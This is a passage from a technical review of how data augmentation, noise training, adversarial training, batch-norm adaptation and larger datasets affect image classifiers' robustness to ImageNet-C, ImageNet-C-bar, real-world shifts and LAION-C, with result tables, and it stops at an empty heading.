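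Adding DeepAugment doesn't remove the weakness. On ImageNet's motion blur, DeepAugment with AugMix scores 61.1% and DeepAugment with PRIME 54.3%.

### How close the training pictures come to the test

Modas and colleagues also measured the resemblance directly. They took 1,000 ImageNet pictures, made the benchmark's 75 corrupted versions of each, and generated 100 augmented samples of each. SimCLRv2, a network trained without labels, converted every picture into a list of features φ. For each corrupted version $\hat x_n^c$ of picture n, they then found the nearest augmented sample $\tilde x_n^t$ and averaged the distances:

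$$\frac{1}{1000\cdot 75}\sum_{n=1}^{1000}\sum_{c=1}^{75}\min_{t\le 100}\left(1-\frac{\phi(\hat x_n^c)^\top\phi(\tilde x_n^t)}{\|\phi(\hat x_n^c)\|_2\,\|\phi(\tilde x_n^t)\|_2}\right).$$

The term in brackets is the cosine distance, which is zero when two feature lists point in the same direction. The results below are in thousandths.

| Pictures compared with the corruptions | Average distance | Median distance |
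|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 25.38 | 6.44 |
| AugMix without mixing | 20.57 | 3.56 |
| AugMix | 17.48 | 2.61 |
| PRIME without mixing | 10.61 | 1.88 |
| PRIME | 7.71 | 1.61 |

On average, the nearest image PRIME generates is less than half as far from a corruption as the nearest one AugMix generates. Most of this difference comes from PRIME's primitives, since PRIME without mixing is already closer than AugMix with mixing. Mixing reduces PRIME's average distance by another 27%.

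A minority of hard-to-imitate corruptions dominates the averages. By the median, PRIME's advantage over AugMix is smaller (1.61 against 2.61). Mixing seems to help mainly with those hard cases, since PRIME is slightly closer without it among the closest quarter of matches. The comparison with clean pictures is also uneven, because the best of 100 samples will usually be closer than a single candidate. SimCLRv2 was trained partly to match pictures with altered colours or added blur, so its distances may understate these changes.

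Modas and colleagues suggest that this closeness may explain PRIME's higher accuracy on ImageNet-C. If so, PRIME succeeds at least partly because its training images resemble the test images. Other researchers had already objected to augmentation in general on these grounds.

### The case that resemblance drives the gains

The benchmark's rules keep the test corruptions out of training. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, argue that this is not enough, because a differently named edit can produce much the same image. In their opening example, none of the CIFAR-10 networks had trained on motion blur, but those trained on overlaid geometric edits handled it much better than a standard network did. Networks trained on colour edits did no better than the standard one.

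To test the idea widely, they needed a distance between transformations rather than between pictures. They took a network with ordinary training and read the features $\hat f$ from its last hidden layer. A transformation t is then represented by the average change it makes to those features:

$$f(t)=\mathbb E_x\left[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\right].$$

Two transformations are similar if their vectors f(t) are close in Euclidean distance.

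Because an augmentation scheme contains many transformations, comparing their average with a corruption is misleading. Mintun and colleagues showed this by training networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur and testing them on impulse noise. As the share of impulse noise in training fell, the distance between the training and test averages grew steadily, but the error stayed low until the share was almost zero. A network evidently needs only occasional examples of a corruption to handle it.

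They therefore use the minimal sample distance, which is the distance from the average corruption to the nearest of many sampled augmentations:

$$d_{\text{MSD}}(p_a,p_c)=\min_{a\in\mathbb A}\left\|f(a)-\mathbb E_{c\sim p_c}[f(c)]\right\|_2.$$

Here $p_a$ is the augmentation scheme, $p_c$ is the corruption with its random variations, and $\mathbb A$ is a set of 100,000 transformations drawn from the scheme.

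The nine basic edits in AugMix can form 512 subsets. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on these subsets and, for each CIFAR-10-C corruption, compared the subset's distance from the corruption with the network's error on it. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely, exceeded 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. It reached 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.86 for motion blur, but was only 0.35 for pixelation, 0.33 for JPEG compression and 0.27 for brightness. Measuring distance with features from a different network gave a similar pattern.

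By the same measure, Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of an image, is close to glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels at random. Despite its name, glass blur behaves more like noise than blur for augmentation purposes. This may be why PRIME beats AugMix by 13 points on glass blur on ImageNet-100 but loses to it on the other blurs.

The correlation alone doesn't prove that resemblance causes the gains. A subset with more edits is more likely to include one close to a corruption, but its greater variety could also lower the error for other reasons. To address this, Mintun and colleagues drew 100,000 AugMix transformations, sorted them by their distance to the CIFAR-10-C corruptions, and trained networks on fixed selections without the consistency loss. Training on about 1,000 random transformations matched the accuracy of the full AugMix scheme. Training on the closest 100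 or so raised accuracy about one point above the full scheme, while training on the most distant lowered it by about five.

Resemblance therefore matters, but much of the gain seems to remain even with the AugMix transformations that least resemble the corruptions. AugMix without the consistency loss has an error of about 13% on CIFAR-10-C, so losing five points of accuracy would raise its error to about 18%, still far below the 27% of standard training. Some of the least similar transformations may still resemble the corruptions a little.

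Training on ordinary photographs may also expose networks to some corruptions. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) compares networks trained on photographs with networks trained on computer-generated pictures. Shot noise lowers accuracy from 80.1% to 56.3% for a ResNet-50 trained on photographs, and from 42.9% to 5.1% for its counterpart trained on generated pictures. The paper attributes the difference to the noise and blur that real photographs already contain. The network trained on generated pictures is also much less accurate on clean pictures, so exposure may not be the only cause.

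Variety helps in this account because a broad scheme is more likely to include something close to an unknown corruption, but variety alone isn't enough. *Affinity and Diversity* (Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 augmentations on CIFAR-10 and 223 on ImageNet. It measured each augmentation's closeness to the clean data by how much it lowers the accuracy of a network trained on clean data, and its variety by how hard the augmented pictures are for a network to fit. Neither measure alone predicted which augmentations worked best. Among augmentations with similar variety, those closer to the clean data did better. These results concern clean accuracy, but they fit the finding that PRIME works best on CIFAR-10 at about a fifth of its chosen strength.

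### A test set of dissimilar corruptions

If gains depend on resemblance, they should shrink on corruptions that look unlike those of ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar to check this:

1. They adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise generators published online, at ten strengths that leave the picture recognisable.
2. They sampled 100,000 candidate sets of ten corruptions at five severities each, keeping a standard network's average error within 1% of its error on ImageNet-C.
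3. For each set, they calculated the average distance from a new corruption to the nearest one in ImageNet-C, using the average feature vectors.
4. They ranked the 30 corruptions by how much each contributed to that distance, averaged the ranking over repeated runs, and kept the top ten.

They fixed the procedure before looking at any augmentation method's results, so they did not pick corruptions on which particular methods fail. They applied all the corruptions in memory, which avoids the effects of JPEG compression. They built a companion set, CIFAR-10-C-bar, the same way.

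The table shows how many points each method gained over standard training for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Stylized-ImageNet training replaces the textures of training images with those of artworks, and ANT adds noise from a second network trained to mislead the classifier.

| Training | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar | Part of the gain that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% |
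| Stylized-ImageNet | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
| ANT | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41% |
| DeepAugment | 11.5 | 6.7 | 58% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% |

Every method gains less on the new corruptions. Patch Gaussian and AugMix perform equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the new ones Patch Gaussian loses almost all its advantage while AugMix keeps more than half. Networks whose robustness comes mainly from other sources, such as their design or more training data, show no consistent decline, so the new set is not simply harder.

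Modas and colleagues tested PRIME, a later method, on the same corruptions. On ImageNet, PRIME gains 15.8 points on ImageNet-C and 9.6 on ImageNet-C-bar, so 61% of the gain remains. On ImageNet-100, the gains are 21.9 and 9.9 points, so 45% remains. The share of lost accuracy that PRIME restores falls from 43% to 27% on ImageNet and from 57% to 30% on ImageNet-100.

PRIME still has the highest average among the single methods in that comparison, but its lead is smaller on the new corruptions. On ImageNet, it beats AugMix by 6.7 points on the old corruptions and 3.1 on the new ones, and it beats DeepAugment by 2.4 points on the old and 1.3 on the new.

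The results by corruption type show where the remaining gain comes from. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Corruption in ImageNet-C-bar | ImageNet-100, standard | ImageNet-100, PRIME | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, PRIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-frequency noise | 34.9 | 66.9 | 19.0 | 41.9 |
| Blue noise sample | 47.6 | 74.9 | 36.2 | 59.5 |
| Concentric sine waves | 29.5 | 53.4 | 14.4 | 26.9 |
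| Plasma noise | 34.6 | 48.6 | 24.3 | 36.4 |
| Perlin noise | 72.1 | 76.8 | 61.6 | 66.5 |
| Caustic refraction | 70.1 | 73.2 | 54.1 | 60.1 |
| Brown noise | 71.3 | 74.3 | 57.8 | 61.4 |
| Inverse sparkles | 45.7 | 47.5 | 20.9 | 28.3 |
| Sparkles | 78.4 | 75.5 | 65.2 | 66.5 |
| Checkerboard | 66.4 | 59.2 | 46.1 | 48.1 |

On ImageNet-100, the top four rows account for 97% of PRIME's total gain. Across the other six, PRIME gains an average of 0.4 points, including losses of 7.2 on checkerboard and 2.9 on sparkles. Checkerboard hides parts of the image, which none of PRIME's primitives do. AugMix, whose shifts and rotations can leave empty areas, raises accuracy on checkerboard from 66.4% to 69.4%.

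PRIME does better on full ImageNet, where accuracy rises on all ten corruptions and the average gain on the lower six rows is 4.2 points. Part of the difference between the datasets probably comes from clean accuracy, which rose with PRIME on ImageNet but fell on ImageNet-100.

Some of the new corruptions may also be more familiar than intended. Mintun and colleagues concede that blue noise sample is similar in concept to impulse noise and that their measure may have failed to detect this. When they recalculated their averages without blue noise sample and checkerboard, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian improved on standard training by at most 0.2 points. PRIME's advantage doesn't depend on blue noise sample, because the same calculation on the published PRIME results for ImageNet leaves a gain of 8.8 points, compared with 4.6 for AugMix.

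Mintun and colleagues can conclude that ImageNet-C scores overstate how much augmentation, including PRIME, helps with dissimilar corruptions. Modas and colleagues can conclude that PRIME's gains extend beyond ImageNet-C and that it still outperforms AugMix and DeepAugment there. Neither result establishes general robustness. Modas and colleagues measured how close PRIME's images are to those in ImageNet-C, but not to those in ImageNet-C-bar. If PRIME's images also resemble single-frequency noise and sine waves, that resemblance could explain the remaining gain too. Measuring the distance to each ImageNet-C-bar corruption separately would help settle this.

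Mintun and colleagues propose that future work treat the corruptions themselves as data. Researchers would tune a method on one group of corruptions and report its accuracy on a dissimilar, held-out group. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "specification overfitting" for the general danger that a measured score improves at the expense of the quality it stands for. It reviews 74 papers that measure some such additional quality, 48 of which checked how improving one score affected others.

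### Artistic styles

Stylized ImageNet, used here as a test set, and ImageNet-R are further from common corruptions than anything in ImageNet-C-bar. Stylized ImageNet keeps an object's overall shape and replaces its texture. Modas and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 scores 7.4% on it with standard training, 11.2% with AugMix, 14.0% with PRIME and 14.2% with DeepAugment. On a stylized version of ImageNet-100, PRIME scores highest at 33.1%, compared with 29.9% for DeepAugment and 18.8% for standard training.

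On ImageNet-R's cartoons and other renditions, PRIME and DeepAugment both reach 42.2% accuracy, six points above standard training. Hendrycks and colleagues measured 92.1% for a standard ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes, so each method restores only about a tenth of the lost accuracy. Combining DeepAugment with AugMix restores about a fifth.

These gains are hard to attribute to near-copies, since filtering or warping a photograph doesn't produce a cartoon. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that varied augmentation makes networks rely less on texture, which would help with both renditions and corruptions. The gains are therefore some evidence for a broader skill, though a small one.

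### From simulated damage to real photographs

ImageNet-C-bar is as artificial as ImageNet-C, and few cameras produce concentric sine waves. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions to see whether robustness to altered pictures goes with robustness to unaltered ones from new sources. To separate robustness from general accuracy, they define effective robustness as

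$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big),$$

where acc₁ is a model's accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is its accuracy on the new pictures, and β gives the acc₂ that one would expect from acc₁, based on models with no special robustness training. They also report relative robustness, the plain gain in acc₂ over the same model without the training method under test, which is the numerator of the share restored.

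A useful method should score above zero on both effective and relative robustness. On one set of video frames, networks trained on worst-case perturbations averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but the ResNet-50s among them averaged −8.5 points of relative robustness, so they were less accurate than the ordinary networks they were meant to improve on.

Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetically altered images at most weakly predicted robustness to natural shifts in unaltered images. Most augmentation methods did not provide effective robustness to the natural shifts, but training on larger and more varied datasets sometimes did.

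The study's unaltered pictures included a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, objects in unusual scenes, neighbouring video frames, and photographs selected because a ResNet-50 mislabelled them. The results are strong evidence that augmentation doesn't prepare a network for every change in its pictures. But none of these sets isolates fog, blur or sensor noise, so the study provides little evidence about whether training on simulated blur helps with real blur.

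Hendrycks and colleagues addressed that question in *The Many Faces of Robustness* by collecting 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr, covering 100 ImageNet classes. Every type of method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these photographs, and the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix had the lowest error. They take this as support for using simulated corruptions as a stand-in for real ones. However, the test covers only blur and predates PRIME. Since PRIME is weakest on blur, AugMix's result on real blur may not hold for PRIME.

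The same paper's results on photographs of shopfronts were less encouraging. Switching to an older camera raised a ResNet-50's error only from 27.2% to 28.6%, which left little room for improvement. Switching from North America to France raised it to 56.7%. AugMix lowered that figure to 55.4%, but DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. French shopfronts differ in architecture and design, and blurs and colour changes don't imitate those differences.

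Mintun and colleagues suggest that the two studies' findings could both hold if gains transfer to real photographs whose damage looks like the simulated kind, such as blur, but not to new scenes or objects. They did not test this on real photographs.

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated and real weather directly, though for segmentation, which labels every pixel, rather than classification. All the models had trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. The researchers tested them on Cityscapes pictures with the 15 simulated corruptions at severity 3, and on ACDC, a set of similar scenes photographed in real fog, rain, snow and darkness.

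Models that did well on the simulated corruptions tended to do well on the real conditions, with a correlation of 0.759 between the average scores. The figures for individual conditions vary widely:

| Simulated corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Simulated snow is a good guide to real snow, even though the two don't look much alike to people. Simulated fog is a poor guide to real fog, and simulated frost is a better one. The low figure for night is less surprising, because the benchmark's brightness corruption only lightens pictures.

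Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that simulated corruptions are a reliable stand-in for comparing models. That is reasonable for the average, but a correlation of 0.759 accounts for only 58% of the variation between models, and the fog result is a reason not to rely on any single type. The study also compares different models rather than the same model with and without augmentation, so even the high correlation for snow doesn't show that a training method that adds ten points on simulated snow would add ten on a snowy road.

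## Other routes to robustness, and where current models stand

Methods other than designed transformations can also recover accuracy lost to corruption. On ImageNet-C, training a ResNet-50 with plain Gaussian noise improves its accuracy by about two-thirds as many points as PRIME does. Adjusting a few of the network's internal statistics to the corrupted images, without retraining, gains almost three-quarters as many points as PRIME. Larger training sets also help, partly because images collected from the web already include noisy, blurred and compressed ones.

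### Training on noise

Training on noise had limited success in earlier experiments. The networks that Geirhos and colleagues trained on uniform noise failed on salt-and-pepper noise, and Ford and colleagues gained only about 4 points on Gaussian noise in the benchmark's published files. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) did much better on the same files in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. They fine-tuned a fully trained ResNet-50, adding Gaussian noise to half of the pictures in each batch. A standard deviation of about 0.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 worked best, which is stronger noise than the benchmark's severity 5 (0.38).

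They also developed adversarial noise training (ANT), which alternates between training the classifier and training a small network that generates noise. The generator learns to maximize the classifier's loss with noise of a fixed magnitude. To keep the classifier from forgetting earlier kinds of noise, 20% of the images get noise from earlier versions of the generator. Without that step, accuracy on ImageNet-C falls from 51.1% to 48.9%. The basic generator treats every pixel independently, while a variant correlates the noise over patches of 3 by 3 pixels, which helps with snow.

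The table compares these methods with AugMix and PRIME. All figures are percentages for ResNet-50. The shares restored and the noise accuracies of the networks trained on noise were calculated from the published averages.

| Training | Clean | All 15 types | Noise types | Other 12 types | Share restored, all | Share restored, other 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1 | 39.2 | 27 | 42.3 | – | – |
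| Gaussian noise, the benchmark's five strengths | 76.1 | 49.2 | 65 | 45.2 | 27% | 9% |
| Gaussian noise, one strength (0.5) | 75.9 | 49.4 | 59 | 47.1 | 28% | 14% |
| ANT, independent pixels | 76.0 | 51.1 | 65 | 47.7 | 32% | 16% |
| ANT, correlated pixels, with Stylized-ImageNet | 74.1 | 52.6 | 61 | 50.6 | 36% | 25% |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 48.3 | 40 | 50.4 | 25% | 24% |
| PRIME | 77.0 | 55.0 | 61 | 53.4 | 43% | 33% |

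Noise training does better than AugMix on the full benchmark but worse on the 12 corruptions other than noise. PRIME adds no noise, yet it does slightly better on the noise types than training with Gaussian noise of strength 0.5, and 6 points better on the other corruptions.

Training on Gaussian noise at the benchmark's own five strengths gives high accuracy on noise but the smallest gain on other corruptions. Gaussian noise is also one of the test corruptions, so Rusak and colleagues print the affected scores in brackets. Speckle noise is a fairer choice because the benchmark supplies it for tuning. Training on it gave 46.4% accuracy over all 15 corruption types, restoring about a fifth of the lost accuracy.

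Training on one kind of noise can also protect against another. In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) trained ResNet-18 networks to sort ImageNet pictures into five broad categories, such as birds and fish. A network trained with Gaussian noise kept 98% of its clean accuracy on salt-and-pepper noise, compared with 79% for a standard network. This seems to contradict Geirhos and colleagues, but, as Rusak and colleagues point out, Geirhos and colleagues used much stronger noise. They also used 16 categories instead of five and trained each of those networks without clean pictures. Noise training can therefore transfer when the noise is moderate, but may fail when it is extreme.

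### Small adversarial perturbations

Adversarial training uses worst-case perturbations instead of random noise and keeps them within a limit ε, which commonly allows each pixel value to change by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. It often lowers accuracy under corruption. One adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Rusak and colleagues tested scored 29.1% on ImageNet-C, ten points below the standard network. It was also about 15 points less accurate on clean images, which may explain much of the deficit.

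Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, showed that the limit strongly affects accuracy on corrupted images. On CIFAR-10-C, a ResNet-18 scored 74.5% with standard training, 73.8% with adversarial training at the usual limit of 8 steps, and 82.7% at a limit of one step. Limiting the Euclidean length of the whole change to 0.1 worked slightly better.

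They attribute adversarial training's advantage over Gaussian noise to where each method trains the network. Noise with standard deviation s in each of a picture's d pixel values has a length of about s√d, so the noisy training pictures lie near the surface of a sphere around the original. For a CIFAR picture and s = 0.05, the radius is about 2.8. Minimizing the average loss on that surface doesn't ensure that the network does well inside the sphere. Adversarial training instead reduces the largest loss anywhere within a small ball around the original.

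In their tests, a network trained only on pictures with noise of strength s = 0.05 had its lowest loss at almost exactly that strength and did worse on cleaner pictures. Leaving half of each batch clean removed most of this effect. The table shows their ResNet-18 results in per cent, along with calculated shares.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10-C | Share restored | ImageNet-100 clean | ImageNet-100-C | Share restored |
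|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1 | 74.6 | – | 86.6 | 47.5 | – |
| Gaussian noise on all pictures | 92.5 | 80.5 | 29% | 86.4 | 46.7 | −2% |
| Gaussian noise on half | 93.2 | 85.0 | 51% | 83.8 | 55.2 | 20% |
| Adversarial, Euclidean limit | 93.6 | 83.4 | 43% | 86.3 | 48.4 | 2% |
| RLAT | 93.1 | 84.1 | 46% | 86.5 | 48.8 | 3% |
| AugMix with consistency loss | 95.0 | 88.6 | 68% | 88.4 | 59.3 | 30% |
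| AugMix with consistency loss, and RLAT | 94.8 | 89.6 | 73% | 87.1 | 61.1 | 35% |

RLAT is their own variant, which perturbs the signals between layers as well as the pixels. If φ(x) is the output of an inner layer and h is the rest of the network, a version with one perturbed layer solves

$$\max_{\tilde\delta}\ \ell\big(h(\phi(x)+\tilde\delta),y\big)\quad\text{such that}\quad\|\tilde\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon.$$

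RLAT approximates training on the worst picture within a given distance under LPIPS, a feature-based measure of distortion. The approximation does not require that a real picture produce the altered signal, so a single gradient step is enough. Training on CIFAR-10 took 1.8 hours with RLAT, 1.3 with ordinary adversarial training and 0.8 with standard training.

Adversarial training restores 43% of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10-C but only 2% on ImageNet-100-C, even though Kireev and colleagues searched for the best limit on perturbation size for both. It is more useful when added to AugMix. RLAT, a form of adversarial training, then gains another 1.0 points on CIFAR-10-C and 1.8 on ImageNet-100-C. On ImageNet-100, the combination is still ten points behind the PRIME network that Modas and colleagues trained on the same classes.

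Training on small adversarial perturbations also makes a network's confidence more reliable. Calibration error is the average gap between how confident a network is and how often it is right. On CIFAR-10-C, it was 16.6% with standard training, 10.5% with adversarial training, and 4.5% with RLAT added to AugMix without the consistency loss.

### Whether the two kinds of robustness go together

Laugros and colleagues compared adversarially trained networks with a standard one on ten perturbations. They left out several of ImageNet-C's noises and blurs, because training on one of them already protected against the others, and added rotation, shifts, flips and hidden areas. Their robustness score is accuracy on perturbed images divided by accuracy on clean ones.

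| Perturbation | Standard network | Four adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.91 to 0.96 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.91 to 0.94 |
| Contrast | 0.87 | 0.73 to 0.78 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.86 to 0.88 |
| Colour | 0.72 | 0.61 to 0.69 |
| Shifts | 0.89 | 0.81 to 0.83 |
| Mean of all ten | 0.85 | 0.84 to 0.85 |

Adversarial training had clear effects on most perturbations, but the means are nearly equal because its gains on noise and blur happened to cancel its losses on contrast, brightness, colour and shifts. Laugros and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness are independent, but the individual results suggest otherwise. A benchmark with more noises and blurs, such as ImageNet-C, would give the same networks a more favourable average. Laugros and colleagues also used perturbation limits of about 1.3 to 13 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, all larger than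 the one-step limit that worked best for Kireev and colleagues.

Kireev and colleagues found that accuracy on fog and contrast fell even with small perturbations. Ford and colleagues had found the same losses after training on noise.

The evidence for independence is stronger in the other direction. A network trained on all ten common perturbations scored 0.97 on them, but against a one-step attack by someone with full access to the network, it scored 0.02, the same as the standard network.

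### Adapting to the corruption at test time

Many networks, including ResNets, contain batch-normalisation layers. These layers subtract the mean μ of each feature map (the output of one filter) and divide by its standard deviation σ, so that later layers receive values on a consistent scale. During training, they calculate μ and σ from each batch of pictures, and afterwards they use fixed values estimated from the training set. Fog or noise changes the mean and standard deviation of the feature maps, so the fixed values no longer match.

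Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, therefore re-estimated the statistics on corrupted pictures. The method needs no labels and leaves the network's weights unchanged. From n test pictures it calculates a mean $\mu_t$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$, then blends them with the training values $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s^2$:

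$$\bar\mu=w\,\mu_s+(1-w)\,\mu_t,\qquad \bar\sigma^2=w\,\sigma_s^2+(1-w)\,\sigma_t^2,\qquad w=\frac{N}{N+n}.$$

The training values are weighted as if they came from N pictures. With N = 16 and n = 8, the training values get two-thirds of the weight and the test values get one-third.

Blending helps because a few pictures give an unreliable estimate. In a simplified model by Schneider and colleagues, which treats the n samples as independent, the expected squared error of the blended mean is

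$$\frac{N^2(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2+n\sigma_t^2}{(N+n)^2},$$

where $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ now stand for the true values under the corruption. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives a best value of $N=\sigma_t^2/(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2$, so a larger shift calls for less weight on the training statistics.

If the corruption moves the mean by a quarter of a standard deviation, the best N is 16. Blending the old mean with the mean of eight new samples then gives a squared error of 0.042σ², compared with 0.063σ² for the old mean alone and 0.125σ² for the new samples alone.

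The next table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-C. Full adaptation used 50,000 images for the standard network and 4,096 for the others.

| Training | No adaptation | Eight pictures | Full adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 39.2 | 48.6 | 50.7 |
| AugMix | 48.3 | 56.3 | 59.8 |
| DeepAugment | 52.6 | 59.0 | 61.2 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 58.1 | 62.2 | 64.5 |

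Adapting the standard network to just eight images restores a quarter of its lost accuracy, and full adaptation restores 31%. Adaptation also further improves networks trained on designed transformations, though a network trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix gains less from it than the standard network does. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) reports similar benefits from independent experiments.

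Modas and colleagues applied the same formula to PRIME. With n = 8 and N = 16, accuracy on ImageNet-100-C rose from 71.6% to 75.3%, which raised the share of lost accuracy restored from 57% to 67%. DeepAugment reached 72.7% under the same conditions. Modas and colleagues did not tune N, so a better value might raise accuracy further.

### Why adaptation is a different task

In the usual benchmark test, a network is given no information about the corruption before it classifies each picture, whereas an adapted network has already processed other pictures with the same corruption at the same severity. Schneider and colleagues argue that this prior exposure is realistic for many uses, such as a car driving through a long sandstorm or a factory camera with dirt on its lens. It is unrealistic for a website that receives a foggy photograph, then a noisy one, then a sharp one.

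In the second situation, with all the corruptions and severities shuffled together, adaptation lowered the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. A score from adaptation on sorted pictures is therefore not directly comparable to a PRIME score, because the two come from different problems.

Adapting to each picture separately is closer to the ordinary test, because the network uses no other corrupted pictures. With N = 16, this lowered the standard ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 71.4, while full adaptation lowered it to 62.2.

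The method also cannot correct every kind of error. It left the error rate above 99% on ImageNet-A, a set of uncorrupted photographs chosen because ResNet-50s misclassify them. Schneider and colleagues infer that the network still extracts useful features from corrupted pictures, but at the wrong scale, whereas on ImageNet-A it relies on the wrong features.

Networks without batch normalisation have no such statistics to adjust. Two ResNet-50s without it had mCEs of 72.0 and 72.4, which is better than the standard network before adaptation but ten points worse than the same network after adaptation.

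### More training data

Schneider and colleagues found that adaptation no longer helped networks trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures and then fine-tuned on ImageNet.

| Network | Extra pictures | mCE | mCE after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 | None | 66.6 | 56.7 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 3.5 billion | 51.7 | 51.6 |
| ResNeXt-101, wider version | 3.5 billion | 45.7 | 47.3 |
| ResNeXt-101 with DeepAugment and AugMix | None | 44.5 | 38.0 |

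The extra images lower the mCE of the same network design by 15 points. They also seem to remove the mismatch in scale that adaptation would otherwise correct. But a ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet, with DeepAugment and AugMix, had a slightly lower mCE than the wider network trained on billions of images, so in 2020 designed transformations could still match the benefit of far more data on this benchmark.

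Models have since grown, and researchers have looked for harder tests. In May 2022, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues added 3D Common Corruptions, which they consider more realistic, to the *RobustBench* leaderboard for ImageNet corruptions.

Li and colleagues raise a more basic objection to ImageNet-C, which is that a model trained on web pictures may do well on it because the model has seen the corruptions before. They searched LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web pictures, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found similar noisy, blurred, snowy and pixelated images. Mintun and colleagues raised the same objection to augmentation, but nobody designed the web data to resemble the test.

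### LAION-C

To test models on unfamiliar damage, Li and colleagues created six distortions that should be rare even on the web:

- **Mosaic** replaces each tile of the picture with another picture of similar average colour.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the picture as short, bent line segments.
- **Glitched** shifts blocks sideways and separates the colour channels.
- **Luminance checkerboard** makes alternate squares brighter and darker.
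- **Geometric shapes** covers the picture with circles, squares and stars.
- **Stickers** covers it with small patches from other pictures.

Each distortion has five levels. The test set contains 131,040 pictures made from 4,368 ImageNet photographs, sorted into 16 everyday categories, so random guessing would score 6.25%. The distortions are not common corruptions in the usual sense. For example, stickers and geometric shapes hide more than 90% of the object at the top level.

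Two measurements support the claim that LAION-C is less familiar than ImageNet-C. Models are less accurate on LAION-C, even when ImageNet-C is reduced to the same 16 categories. LAION-C's pictures also differ more from LAION's. The Fréchet inception distance, which compares the distribution of features in two sets of pictures, is about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. However, neither measurement separates unfamiliar distortions from severe ones, and LAION-C, unlike ImageNet-C-bar, was not matched to ImageNet-C in difficulty.

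For the human comparison, 19 students viewed each picture for 2.5 seconds and had another 2 seconds to choose a category. The viewing time was far longer than the 200 milliseconds that Geirhos and colleagues allowed in 2018. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five levels.

| Model or observer | All six | Luminance | Shapes | Stickers | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
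| EVA-G | 67.5 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 48.8 | 53.6 | 70.8 |
| EVA02-L | 66.8 | 93.6 | 76.4 | 40.6 | 53.6 | 58.2 | 78.2 |
| ViT-H | 57.3 | 88.2 | 64.4 | 24.6 | 45.2 | 51.2 | 69.8 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 42.8 | 45.4 | 65.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2 | 84.4 | 60.9 | 38.1 | 34.9 | 37.0 | 46.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 19.9 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 20.8 |
| Best human observer | 55.2 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 58.0 | 55.3 | 78.7 |
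| Average human observer | 47.0 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 50.8 | 43.6 | 71.0 |

The best models beat the best people by 12 points overall, but that lead comes from the luminance, shapes and stickers distortions. On mosaic and glitched pictures, the best people are still slightly ahead. Each student saw only two of the six distortions, so the best observer's overall score of 55.2% must combine results from several people.

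Li and colleagues suggest that models may also succeed on covered pictures largely by using whatever background remains visible, such as water around a boat, rather than by recognising the object. The models' mistakes also differ from people's. Agreement between models and people reached only about 0.45 on a scale where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means errors on exactly the same pictures.

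ResNet-50, the network used for most results on designed transformations, scores less than half the human average. More data does not fully explain the newer models' lead. The two EVA models learned from about 30 and 38 million images by filling in hidden parts, and they beat a ViT-H that learned to match two billion images to their captions. The models also differ in design and image size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, general-purpose models that accept images as well as text, date from 2024. Their developers have replaced them several times since, so their scores are weak evidence of how current systems perform.

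### Whether training on transformations still helps large models

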